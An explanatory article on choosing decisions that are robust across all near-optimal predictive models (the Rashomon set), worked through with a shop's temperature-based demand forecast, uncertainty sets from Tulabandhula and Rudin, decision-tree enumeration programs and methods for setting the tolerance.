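# Choosing decisions that hold up under every model that fits the training data

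## Why one fitted model is not enough to decide on

A predictive model is a formula that turns the facts of a new case into a forecast. Shops use these models to order stock, banks to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals to choose treatments. They usually find the model that fits past data best, then take the action that looks best under it. But many models will usually fit the same data almost equally well, and they can lead to different actions. One remedy, which combines ideas from statistics and operations research, is to keep every model that fits nearly as well as the best one and choose the action whose worst result across them is least bad.

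A shop with one product illustrates the problem. The product sells better on hot days. The shop has recorded the temperature and the number of units customers wanted on each of 20 days. The temperatures average 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The straight line that best fits these records predicts demand of 100 units at 20 °C, plus 4 units for every degree above that. Its mean squared error is 400, so its predictions are typically off by about 20 units. Tomorrow will be 35 °C, so the line predicts demand of 100 + 4 × 15 = 160 units. Each unit costs the shop 1, sells for 4 and is worthless if unsold at closing time. The shop must decide how many to order.

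### Why many models end up nearly tied

Before fitting anything, an analyst has to decide which models to consider at all. That family is the hypothesis class. It might be all straight lines, as in the shop, or all decision trees of depth three (a decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction). The training loss of a model is its average error on the data at hand. For a line f and n days with temperatures xᵢ and demands yᵢ, the squared-error version is

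(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

and the fitted model is the member of the class for which this number is lowest.

The shop needs predictions for future days, so it wants a model with low true expected loss, meaning the average error over all the days that the same process could produce. It can't compute this loss from 20 records. The training loss is only an estimate, and a model can have the lowest training loss partly because its errors happened to be small on those days.

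*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives a bound from statistical learning theory. With high probability, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most of the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of observations and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is. Ignoring constants, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a class with d = 10, the bound is about 0.1 with 1,000 observations and about 0.01 with 100,000. If the expected losses of two models differ by less than this, their training losses are weak evidence of which is better. The bound has to hold for every model in the class at once, so it is pessimistic about any particular pair, and it is better to look at the shop's own lines.

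Suppose we pivot the fitted line about its midpoint, so that demand rises by 3 or 5 units per degree instead of 4. The variance of the temperatures is 25, so changing the slope by 1 adds 25 × 1² to the mean squared error.

| Extra demand per degree | Mean squared error on the 20 days | Predicted demand at 25 °C | Predicted demand at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 425 | 115 | 145 |
| 4 (fitted) | 400 | 120 | 160 |
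| 5 | 425 | 125 | 175 |

The typical miss rises from 20 units to 20.6, too small a change to notice. The records are also consistent with the other lines. If the real slope were 5 and demand scattered around the line by 20 units, slopes fitted to new samples of 20 such days would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a fitted slope of 4 would not be unusual.

The last two columns matter most for the decision. On a 25 °C day, the three lines lie within 10 units of each other. At 35 °C, the query point (the new case that needs a decision), they spread over 30 units. Training loss is an average over days like those in the records, and tomorrow is three standard deviations hotter than the average recorded day. Models with nearly equal training loss can therefore disagree widely about the day the shop has to plan for.

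### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different equations, within one class of functions, that reach about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. Breiman did not claim to be the first to notice the effect, and quoted a similar remark from a 1989 textbook by Peter McCullagh and John Nelder.

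Breiman's simplest example is finding the best linear regression that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. He wrote that many of the resulting regressions generally have errors within 1% of the lowest, and they can use quite different variables. He found the same effect in other kinds of models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a decision tree that looked quite different from the original and had almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

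For some model classes, computers can now list the models that tie or nearly tie for best performance. Parikh cites an enumeration that found more than 1,000 decision trees within 1% of the best performance on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. He also cites work in which the choice of model changed the classification of over 10% of individuals. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, conclude that accuracy alone cannot justify picking one model over the others.

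When two models fit the training data equally well, the choice between them affects the decision only if their predictions differ at the query point. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer of a neural network, along with their weights, changes its parameters but not its predictions, so the decision stays the same.

The effect is also stronger in some problems than in others. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise in the outcomes. Noise makes measured losses vary more from sample to sample, which makes complicated models generalise badly. Analysts then turn to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. She saw this when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, where no sophisticated method improved on plain logistic regression. She expects the effect to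 be weaker in tasks like recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right label is not random. Demand for a shop's goods is noisy, like the manhole records, so the effect should be strong there too.

Breiman himself suggested averaging over many competing models as a fix, and this often predicts better than any single model. It changes nothing for the shop, because the average of 145, 160 and 175 is 160 again. The average is still a single forecast, and it leaves out the spread that should worry the shop.

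### Noise, the choice of model, and the wrong class

A forecast can be uncertain in several ways, and the method deals with only one of them. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a study of climate policy, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) separate risk within a model, ambiguity across models, and misspecification of the whole set of models, all of which are present in the shop.

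Outcome noise is the variation that would remain even if the shop knew the right line. Two days at 25 °C do not bring in the same number of customers. More records would help the shop measure this scatter but would not reduce it.

More data usually helps identify the best line. With 2,000 days instead of 20, spread over the same temperatures, the fitted slope would vary by about 0.09 instead of 0.9. But if every hot day in the records fell on a weekend and every cool day on a weekday, the data could not separate the effect of heat from the effect of weekends, and more records of the same kind would not help. Parikh calls such ties between explanations structural. Breaking them requires either different data, such as records from a hot Tuesday, or an assumption that the existing data cannot check.

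Finally, the true relationship may not be a straight line. Demand might level off above 30 °C because people stay at home. This is misspecification, and collecting data on more days at ordinary temperatures would make the estimate of the best-fitting line more precise, but the line would still be wrong.

Keeping all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one addresses doubt about which model to use, but it does not by itself protect against a model class that leaves out the truth. Ghirri and colleagues make a similar point about the classic rule of choosing the action with the best worst case over a set of models. They note that the statistician Abraham Wald, to whom the rule goes back, assumed that the set contained the correct model.

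### What goes wrong when the fit is treated as the truth

Ordinary practice has two steps. The analyst estimates the unknown quantities from data, then puts the estimates into an optimisation problem and solves it as if they were exact. If the shop orders q units and customers want D, its profit is

4 × min(q, D) − q

With D fixed at 160, the best order is 160 and the profit is 480.

These ordering calculations ignore outcome noise and treat each line's prediction as tomorrow's actual demand. A shop that allowed for noise would order more than 160 units even if it were certain of the line, because a missed sale costs it 3 and an unsold unit only 1. If the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 units, the shop would order about 13 extra. Ignoring noise keeps the arithmetic short and isolates the effect of uncertainty about the line.

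Suppose that one of the other lines in the table is right. If demand is 145, an order of 160 earns 4 × 145 − 160 = 420. If demand is 175, it still earns 480, because the shop has only 160 to sell. So the shop can't earn more than the 480 it expected from that order, and it earns less if the forecast was too high.

A related effect appears whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three alternatives that are all worth zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen alternative is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a positive error.

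In larger problems the damage can be far worse. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) took 90 linear programs (problems of optimizing a linear objective subject to linear constraints) from a standard test library. They solved each one in the usual way, then randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measured quantities by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90, the original solution then violated some constraint by more than half of that constraint's limit. In one problem with 1,000 variables, the worst combination of errors this small made the solution violate a single constraint by 450% of its limit.

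An error in the fourth digit can do that when a constraint holds only because very large positive and negative terms almost cancel. A tiny percentage change in one of those terms is no longer tiny compared with the constraint's limit. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, where several constraints hold with nothing to spare. The solver does not avoid corners where large terms cancel, since on paper they are the best points available.

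The 13 problems are not typical, since the other 77 did not fail this badly. The shop's problem is milder still, because it has only one quantity to choose and its profit falls steadily as the forecast gets worse. But its forecast could easily be off by 10%, a thousand times the error in that experiment.

### Protecting the decision instead of trusting the estimate

Robust optimisation starts by giving up the single estimate. The analyst specifies an uncertainty set U, which holds all the values that the unknown quantities might take, and looks for the decision x that solves

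minimum over x of [ maximum over u in U of cost(x, u) ]

The inner maximum finds the worst case for a given decision, and the outer minimum picks the decision whose worst case has the lowest cost. For profits, the inner problem is a minimum and the outer problem is a maximum. The decision must also satisfy any constraints for every value in the set. The idea goes back to Soyster's four-page note *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), which defined the allowed decisions by the containment of one set in another instead of by a list of inequalities with fixed coefficients. The idea became popular only in the late 1990s.

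This leaves open how to choose the uncertainty set. Users often pick a range around the estimate, and the answer is then only as good as that range. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2013), in *Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, connected the set to Breiman's observation that many models can fit the data about equally well. The predictions of those models for the new case can form the core of the set. The set then adapts to each case, so that, in their example, an ice cream parlour in Boston does not budget for record summer sales in the middle of winter. Zhu, Xie and Sim, in *Joint Estimation and Robustness Optimization*, also build the set from the fitting procedure, by including every estimate whose fit is within a chosen gap of the best.

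The shop first chooses a hypothesis class and finds the fitted model. It then sets a tolerance, ε, for how far a model's training loss may exceed the lowest one. The models within this tolerance form the near-optimal set. For each order it could place, the shop finds the worst result that any model in the set predicts for a 35 °C day, and it chooses the order whose worst result is least bad. Finally, it checks how much profit that order gives up if the fitted line is right.

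## Building the set of models that fit

For a hypothesis class F, a training loss L and a fitted model f̂, the near-optimal set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

In the shop, F contains all straight lines and L(f̂) is 400. If the shop sets ε at 20, which is 5% of that loss, it keeps every line with a mean squared error of 420 or less. The lines with slopes of 3 and 5 have errors of 425, so they are excluded. Some papers state the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest loss, which is equivalent.

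*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also defines a true set, which contains the models whose expected loss is close to the lowest possible. This set may differ from the one the shop can compute. If the tolerance is too small, the computed set may leave out the best line for future days.

### The ellipse of near-optimal lines

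For straight lines and squared error, a short calculation gives the whole set. Describe each line by its prediction at the average temperature, 20 °C, and by its slope. For the fitted line these are 100 and 4. Now change the first by Δa and the second by Δb. If the fitted line missed demand on day i by rᵢ, and that day was hᵢ degrees warmer than average, the new line misses by rᵢ − Δa − hᵢΔb. Squaring this and averaging over the 20 days gives

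L = 400 + Δa² + 25Δb²

The cross terms vanish. The misses of a least-squares line average zero and have no correlation with temperature, and the hᵢ average zero because they measure distance from the mean. The 25 is the variance of the temperatures. The near-optimal lines are therefore those with

Δa² + 25Δb² ≤ ε

On a graph of Δa against Δb, this is an ellipse with the fitted line at its centre. With ε = 20, a line with the fitted slope can be up to 4.47 units above or below the fitted line, and a line through the same midpoint can differ from it in slope by up to 0.89.

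With more input variables the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per day and a column of ones for the constant, and let β be the list of coefficients. The condition is then

(β − β̂)ᵀ (XᵀX/n) (β − β̂) ≤ ε

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves the formula for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. Least squares is the case with no penalty. Published versions of the formula often use the sum of squared errors instead of the average, which makes the tolerance n times larger. The shop's tolerance of 20 would become 400.

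The shop cares about predictions more than coefficients. On a day h degrees warmer than average, a line in the set predicts Δa + hΔb more than the fitted line. The largest value this can take within the ellipse is

√(ε × (1 + h²/25))

This follows from substituting v = 5Δb, which turns the ellipse into a circle of radius √ε and the change in the prediction into Δa + (h/5)v. The change is greatest when (Δa, v) lies on the circle in the direction of the vector (1, h/5), and its maximum is the radius times the length of that vector.

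| Temperature | Fitted prediction | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 100 | 95.53 | 104.47 |
| 25 °C | 120 | 113.68 | 126.32 |
| 30 °C | 140 | 130.00 | 150.00 |
| 35 °C | 160 | 145.86 | 174.14 |

The range at 35 °C is more than three times as wide as at 20 °C, because a change in slope has more effect further from the average temperature. In the formula, h²/25 is the squared distance from that average, measured in standard deviations. Tomorrow's temperature is three standard deviations from the average, so this term is 9, and uncertainty about the slope accounts for nearly all of the range.

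The line that predicts 174.14 units at 35 °C predicts 101.41 at 20 °C and rises by 4.85 units per degree. It gives the highest prediction only for a 35 °C day. For a 20 °C day, the highest prediction comes from a line with the same slope as the fitted line but 4.47 units above it. The worst model therefore depends on the day's temperature, so the shop can't pick one pessimistic line in advance and use it all year.

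The same calculation works with any number of inputs. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use it to advise people whom a model has refused, for example for a loan, on changes that would win approval from every near-optimal model. They show that the lowest prediction over the ellipsoid at a point x is

β̂ᵀx − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the shop, H has 2 and 50 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the square root comes to 14.14, as in the table.

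This requires H to have an inverse, which it lacks when the data cannot separate the effects of two inputs. Suppose the shop had recorded only whether each day was hot or cool and whether it was a weekend or a weekday. If every weekend day was hot and every weekday was cool, a model could add 1,000 units to the weekend effect and subtract 1,000 from the heat effect without changing its loss. The ellipsoid would be infinitely long in that direction, and the range of predictions for a hot Tuesday would be infinite. A penalty on large coefficients makes the range finite, but the penalty then determines its width, because the data include no hot weekdays or cool weekends.

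### How the class, the loss and the penalty change the set

The ellipse depends on three choices that the analyst makes before setting the tolerance. The most important is the hypothesis class. Suppose the shop adds a squared-temperature term to allow curves as well as straight lines. If the recorded temperatures follow a normal distribution and the best-fitting curve is the straight line, the half-width at 35 °C becomes √(20 × (1 + 9 + 32)), or about 29. The predictions now run from 131 to 189, twice the earlier range, with the same data and the same ε. The range widens because a curve can bend gently enough to fit ordinary days and still be far from the straight line at 35 °C.

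Models in a larger class don't always disagree more away from the data. A regression tree sorts the days into groups and predicts the average demand of each group. If the hottest group in the records averaged 27 °C, a tree would predict about 128 units for a 35 °C day. Most near-optimal trees would give a similar figure, because no tree can continue an upward trend beyond its last group. Trees would give the shop a narrow range around 128, and lines would give a wider one around 160, with no overlap. A narrow range can therefore result from the limits of the class, so it isn't enough to show that a prediction is accurate.

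The shape of the set depends on the loss function. With mean absolute error, the set of lines is a polygon instead of an ellipse, and one unusual day has less influence because its error is not squared. With classification error, the loss changes only when the prediction for some record changes, so whole groups of models have exactly the same loss. The loss function also determines the units of the tolerance, so a tolerance of 20 means 20 squared units of demand under squared error and 20 units of demand under mean absolute error.

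Many analysts also add a penalty for complexity, called regularisation. Hsu and colleagues define the set by the penalised score, which is the training loss plus λ times the model's complexity. The penalty shifts the set as well as shrinking it, so a penalty that improves predictions on ordinary days can remove the models that matter most on an unusual one. Suppose the shop adds 5 times the squared slope to its loss. The best slope falls from 4 to 3.33, and a line stays in the set if Δa² + 30Δb² ≤ 20, measured from the new best line. At 35 °C the predictions now run from 137 to 163. The set has lost the steep lines that predicted demand above 163, although some of them fit the records better than the flat lines that remain. The flattest remaining line has a squared error, without the penalty, 55 above the minimum.

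The usual penalty for decision trees adds a fixed amount to the score for each leaf, or final group. If that amount is 0.02, an extra leaf has to correct 2% of all records to offset its penalty. If the best tree scores 0.300 and the tolerance is 3% of that, the limit is 0.309. A copy of the best tree with one useless extra leaf scores 0.320 and is excluded. The penalty keeps trivial variants out of the set, but it also removes trees that use a leaf for a small group of unusual cases.

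### Adding the outcome noise

The range from 145.86 to 174.14 contains predictions of average demand on 35 °C days, and demand on any one day scatters around that average. Even if the fitted line were exactly right, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 would put demand outside this range on 48% of such days. At 20 °C, where the lines agree best, the same noise would put demand outside the lines' range on 82% of days.

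Tulabandhula and Rudin therefore build the uncertainty set in two layers. They find the lowest and highest predictions of all the good models for the new case, then widen the interval by a band E on each side:

[ lowest prediction − E, highest prediction + E ]

With a band of 40 units, which is two standard deviations of the noise, the shop's interval becomes 105.86 to 214.14. If the decision depends on several unknown quantities, such as demand for several products, the method builds an interval for each and protects against every combination of values in those intervals.

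The band rests on an assumption. The analyst must know a width E such that outcomes fall within E of the best model in the class, except with some small probability δₑ. For normal noise and a band of two standard deviations, δₑ is about 4.6%. Tulabandhula and Rudin also derive a tolerance large enough for the set to contain that best model with probability at least 1 − δ. They then prove that a decision which satisfies its constraints everywhere in the uncertainty set will satisfy them for m new outcomes with probability at least

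(1 − δ) × (1 − δₑ)ᵐ

With δ = 5%, the guarantee is about 91% for one product and 60% for ten. A shop with many products would need a wider band to keep the same guarantee.

The guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same process as the records. It also holds only on average over all the days that process produces, most of which are mild. If demand scatters more in hot weather, a band of 40 can contain demand on 95% of days overall but miss it much more often at 35 °C.

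Goldfarb and Iyengar (2003) also used a set of regression coefficients and a noise band in an earlier method for choosing investments. Tulabandhula and Rudin explain that this method derives an ellipsoid of the same shape from a confidence region, so it has to assume a linear relationship and normally distributed errors. Their construction makes neither assumption and works with any bounded loss function.

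They also propose a variant in which the width of the band can change from case to case. It uses quantile models, which predict a level that demand stays below on a chosen share of days. To fit a model for the share τ, the analyst replaces squared error with the pinball loss:

- τ × (y − prediction), if the outcome y is above the prediction;
- (1 − τ) × (prediction − y), if it is below.

For τ = 0.95, the penalty for guessing one unit too low is 19 times the penalty for guessing one unit too high, so the best line has about 95% of the days below it. For τ = 0.05, the penalties are swapped, and about 5% of the days lie below the line.

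The analyst builds one set of near-optimal models for the 5% level and another for the 95% level. The uncertainty set is the interval from the lowest to the highest prediction across both sets of models. If the near-optimal lines at 35 °C predict 110 to 140 units for the 5% level and 180 to 215 for the 95% level, the interval is 110 to 215. The analyst then widens it to allow for the gap between the best quantile line in the class and the true quantile. If demand varies more on hot days, the lower and upper lines move apart as the temperature rises, so the interval is wider on those days.

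Tulabandhula and Rudin consider this the most natural of their constructions, but it needs more data. Among 20 daily records, only one should lie above the 95% line, so a single freak day could move the line a long way. The proven guarantee is also weaker. With δ = 5%, levels of 5% and 95%, and an allowance that never fails, the guaranteed probability is 80% for one outcome and only 25% for ten.

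### Sets of outcomes around one model

There is a simpler way to get an interval of outcomes, which does without a set of models. Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, keep only the fitted model and include every outcome y whose loss from its prediction is small enough:

{ y : loss(y, f̂(x)) ≤ ρ }

Like the near-optimal set, this set is defined by a tolerance, but it contains possible outcomes for tomorrow under a fixed model rather than possible models for fixed records. With squared error, the shop's set is an interval extending √ρ on each side of 160.

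To choose ρ, the analyst holds out N records not used in fitting, computes the model's loss on each and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. For a failure rate of α, ρ is the loss at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 records and α = 5%, ρ is the 95th smallest loss. If tomorrow's record comes from the same process as the held-out records, its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 losses, so it exceeds ρ with probability at most 5%. A decision that meets its constraint for every outcome in the set therefore breaks it with probability at most 5%.

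This needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the complexity of the model, and a poor model gets a larger ρ. It does need enough records to hold some out. For a 5% failure rate, N must be at least 19, so the shop would have to hold out 19 of its 20 days, leaving one to fit the line. For a 10% failure rate, it would need to hold out nine, leaving 11.

Bertsimas and Boucher criticise earlier methods for needing far more data. Tulabandhula and Rudin, and later Sun and colleagues (2023), rely on general bounds from learning theory. Bertsimas and Boucher calculate that the method of Sun and colleagues needs at least 240,000 validation records to guarantee a constraint 90% of the time, but they give no figure for Tulabandhula and Rudin's method. Tulabandhula and Rudin suggest replacing the theoretical term in their tolerance with a parameter that the analyst chooses, which makes the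 method usable on small datasets but means the proof no longer covers it.

In one of Bertsimas and Boucher's tests on artificial data, a seller chose how much to order when demand could be either 1 or 10, with ten variables that helped predict which. The rival method ignored those variables, and its average cost at a 10% failure rate was about 28 at every noise level. Their set reduced the cost to 5.4 when the variables predicted demand almost perfectly, and to 15.8 at the highest noise level. At a 1% failure rate and the highest noise level, the cost was 25.6, so most of the advantage had gone. The result shows the value of using predictive information, but it doesn't show whether one model is enough, since no method in the comparison used a set of models.

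In a second experiment they chose investments among five assets, using a more specialised guarantee for squared error. With 5,000 training records and little noise, their set had a radius of 0.29, against 2.14 for a standard ellipsoid that did not use the predictive variables. At the highest noise level, their set's radius was 2.45, larger than the standard set's 2.18, but a version that also predicted how noisy each case would be reduced the radius to 1.86. With only 1,000 records and little noise, that version had a radius of 2.56 and did worse than the standard set, because estimating the noise case by case takes a lot of data.

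A single-model set can fail more often than promised at unusual query points. If the fitted line is right and the noise is normal, the shop's √ρ for a 5% failure rate is about 39, and the interval at 35 °C is 121 to 199. The interval at 20 °C is just as wide, although the shop knows much more about such days. If the true line is instead the highest one in the near-optimal set, average demand at 35 °C is 174.14, and demand falls outside the interval on 11% of such days, more than twice the promised rate. The guarantee still holds on average, because 35 °C days are rare in the process that produced the records.

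| Construction | Interval at 20 °C | Interval at 35 °C | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of all near-optimal lines | 95.53 to 104.47 | 145.86 to 174.14 | Outcome noise |
| Outcomes around the fitted line | 61 to 139 | 121 to 199 | Doubt about the line at this temperature |
| Near-optimal lines plus a band of 40 | 55.53 to 144.47 | 105.86 to 214.14 | Relationships outside the class |

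The combined interval is the most complete and the widest. It covers the most extreme line and an extreme day at the same time, which is a cautious way to add two sources of uncertainty.

### Listing the near-optimal trees

Decision trees have no smooth coefficients, so the near-optimal ones don't form an ellipsoid and programs have to search for them. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) report in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that the near-optimal set can exceed 10¹² trees with only ten yes-no features and a maximum depth of four. TreeFARMS, a program from 2022, lists every tree within a given tolerance, but in no particular order. If it runs out of time, the best trees may not be among those it has found.

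Arslan and colleagues built a program called SORTD that produces the trees in order, best first. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of its left and right branches, and lower scores are better. For each possible first question, the program keeps sorted lists of left and right branches. The best tree with that first question joins the top branch from each list. The next best replaces one of those branches with its runner-up. In their example, the best branches score 0.10 each, so the best tree scores 0.20. The runner-up scores 0.32 on the right and 0.40 on the left, so the next candidates score 0.42 and 0.50. The program outputs the tree at 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. It finds the branches in the same way, and only when it needs them.

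The order matters for a worst-case decision because, if the user stops the search early, the trees found so far still form a complete near-optimal set, but for a smaller tolerance. SORTD also handles regression trees, which predict quantities such as demand, whereas TreeFARMS handles only classification. In experiments by Arslan and colleagues, SORTD ran up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of a complete list for more speed. Before exploring a question, their program PRAXIS uses a quick heuristic to complete the tree on both sides. If the result scores worse than the tolerance allows, the program drops the question. If it later finds a better branch on one side, it allows the other side a larger share of the permitted loss and searches again. Heile and colleagues compared the programs on trees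 of depth five, with a leaf charge of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-no features | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | Did not finish |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 seconds | 365 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Did not finish | Did not finish |

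SORTD's main advantage in these tests was that it could finish large problems. It finished 22 of the 24 datasets in the main comparison, while TreeFARMS finished only four. TreeFARMS was faster on three of those four. A program counted as not finishing if it needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit it was given, but the program can miss others that qualify. It misses a tree when the heuristic completes it badly and the program drops a question that a better completion would have saved. Heile and colleagues measured how many trees it missed on 22 datasets where they could compute the exact set. On every dataset, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average, and on most it found all of them. They conclude that the missing trees are unlikely to affect later uses of the set.

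That is reasonable for averages, such as how often the good trees rely on a certain feature, but a worst case can depend on a single tree. The missing trees are the ones on which the heuristic did badly, so they are not a random sample, and nobody has checked whether their predictions are unusual. Heile and colleagues prove that raising the limit enough recovers every missing tree, and the user can then discard the extra ones. But the increase needed depends on how far the heuristic falls short of the best completion, which the user generally doesn't know.

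### Approximating and sampling larger classes

For some smooth models, an ellipsoid still approximates the set well. The loss in logistic regression is only roughly quadratic near its minimum, and Turbal and colleagues use the ellipsoid that matches the curvature of the loss at the fitted model. For a neural network, they freeze every layer except the last and treat the output as a linear function of what the frozen layers compute. This is fast, but it leaves out every network whose earlier layers differ from those of the fitted one.

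*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) covers models that add up a separate step function for each input. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, the set of near-optimal models is convex, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. The method searches for the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside this set. Nearly every model in the ellipsoid is near-optimal, but the ellipsoid leaves out the set's outlying corners, which may contain the models with the most extreme predictions.

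For whole neural networks, researchers usually collect a sample of models that fit. The simplest way is to retrain the network with different random starting weights and keep the versions whose loss is within the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) instead trains one network and makes copies by randomly deleting some weights or multiplying weights by random numbers close to 1. It keeps the copies whose loss stays within the tolerance. On six small datasets, the version with random multipliers produced each model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining. At the same tolerance, the copies' predictions also mostly differed from each other more than the retrained networks' predictions did.

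A third method in the comparison, adversarial weight perturbation, pushes the weights in the direction that most changes a chosen prediction while keeping the loss within the tolerance. It found the most disagreement but was more than 1,000 times slower than dropout on the four datasets where the paper reports its running time. In very large networks, dropout may find only models close to the one it started from, and can then do worse than retraining. The paper suggests retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each.

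All three methods underestimate the true range of predictions, because a sample can't contain a model more extreme than the most extreme one in the full set. The shortfall grows sharply with the number of coefficients. If the shop drew 100 lines evenly from its ellipse, the highest prediction among them would typically lie about 94% of the way from 160 to the true maximum of 174.14. With 100 coefficients instead of two, the highest prediction from 100 models drawn evenly from an ellipsoid would typically lie only about a quarter of the way to the maximum. Even with 10,000 models, it would lie less than 40% of the way. This is because, when there are many coefficients, almost every model in the set differs from the fitted one mostly in ways that don't affect the given prediction.

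It is therefore better to search for the extreme directly where possible. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that solve an optimisation problem to find the highest or lowest value of a property within the set, without listing the models. Researchers have used these methods to bound how much a model relies on a feature, or how unfair it can be. For a worst-case decision, the property is the prediction at the query point. The shop's formula does this, finding both ends of the range, 145.86 and 174.14, without listing any lines.

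## Setting the tolerance

The shop kept every line whose mean squared error was within 5% of the lowest, but the 5% was arbitrary. A better tolerance would reflect how far the true line's error on the training data could exceed the lowest by chance, which depends on how many days the shop has recorded.

### What a fixed percentage means

Suppose demand really follows some straight line, with normal noise of variance 400 around it. The true line will almost never have the lowest training loss, because the fitted line also adapts to the accidents of the sample. Over repeated samples of n days, the quantity

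n × (L(true line) − L(f̂)) / 400

has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of two squared standard normal variables. There are two because a line has two coefficients. With n = 20, a tolerance of 20 keeps the true line if this quantity is at most 1, which happens in only 39% of samples.

The shop needs only one prediction, though, which is easier to get right. At 35 °C, the fitted line's prediction has a standard error (the standard deviation of its error across samples) of 20 × √((1 + 9)/20) = 14.14 units. The near-optimal range has the same half-width, so it contains the true average demand on 35 °C days in 68% of samples.

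| Days recorded | Standard error at 35 °C | Half-width for ε = 20, in standard errors | Samples in which the range contains the true average | ε needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.1 | 1 | 68% | 77 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 99.8% | 7.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 10 | Almost all | 0.77 |

With a fixed tolerance of 20, the range at 35 °C is 28 units wide no matter how many days the shop records. After 2,000 days, the shop would still be guarding against lines ten standard errors from the fitted one.

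ε must be 3.84 × 400/n for 95% coverage of one prediction, and 5.99 × 400/n for 95% coverage of both coefficients jointly. With 20 days, these values are 77 and 120, or 19% and 30% of the lowest loss. With 2,000 days, they fall to 0.19% and 0.30%.

These figures treat the noise variance as known. In practice the shop has to estimate it from the same 20 days, and 400 is slightly too low because least squares minimizes the squared errors on those days. Tulabandhula and Rudin describe the textbook correction, which divides the sum of squared errors by n − 2 instead of n and uses the F distribution instead of the chi-squared. This correction raises the two tolerances to about 98 and 158. With 2,000 days it makes almost no difference.

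Fixed percentages cause the same trouble with trees. Suppose two trees have the same number of leaves and are equally accurate in the long run, but disagree on 10% of cases. The chance difference between their error rates on n records has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n), which is 0.01 for 1,000 records and 0.001 for 100,000. If the best score is 0.300, a tolerance of 3% allows a gap of 0.009, which is less than one standard deviation in the smaller dataset and nine in the larger.

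### A tolerance from learning theory

Tulabandhula and Rudin's tolerance needs neither a straight line nor normal noise. For a loss that lies between 0 and some maximum M, it is

ε = 2R + 4M × √(log(3/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the set leaves out the best model in the class, the one with the lowest expected loss. R is the empirical Rademacher average, which measures how well the class can fit noise. To compute it, the analyst gives each record a random plus or minus sign, multiplies each model's loss on that record by the sign, and averages each model's results over the records. The analyst then takes the largest absolute average for any model in the class. R is the mean of this maximum over all possible assignments of signs. A flexible class can match almost any pattern of signs, so it has a high R.

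The proof compares the training loss L with the expected loss, written here as E. Let f* be the best model in the class. The set contains f* if L(f*) − L(f̂) is at most ε. Since E(f*) cannot exceed E(f̂),

L(f*) − L(f̂) ≤ [L(f*) − E(f*)] + [E(f̂) − L(f̂)]

The bracket with f* involves a single model that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, applies. It shows that the bracket is at most M√(log(3/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ/3.

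The bracket with f̂ is harder to bound because f̂ depends on the sample. The proof therefore bounds the largest gap between L and E over the whole class. Except with probability at most δ/3, this gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher average plus another M√(log(3/δ)/2n). Replacing the expected Rademacher average with that of the actual sample adds at most 2M√(log(3/δ)/2n), except with the remaining probability δ/3. The coefficients of M√(log(3/δ)/2n) in the three steps are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to the 4 in the formula.

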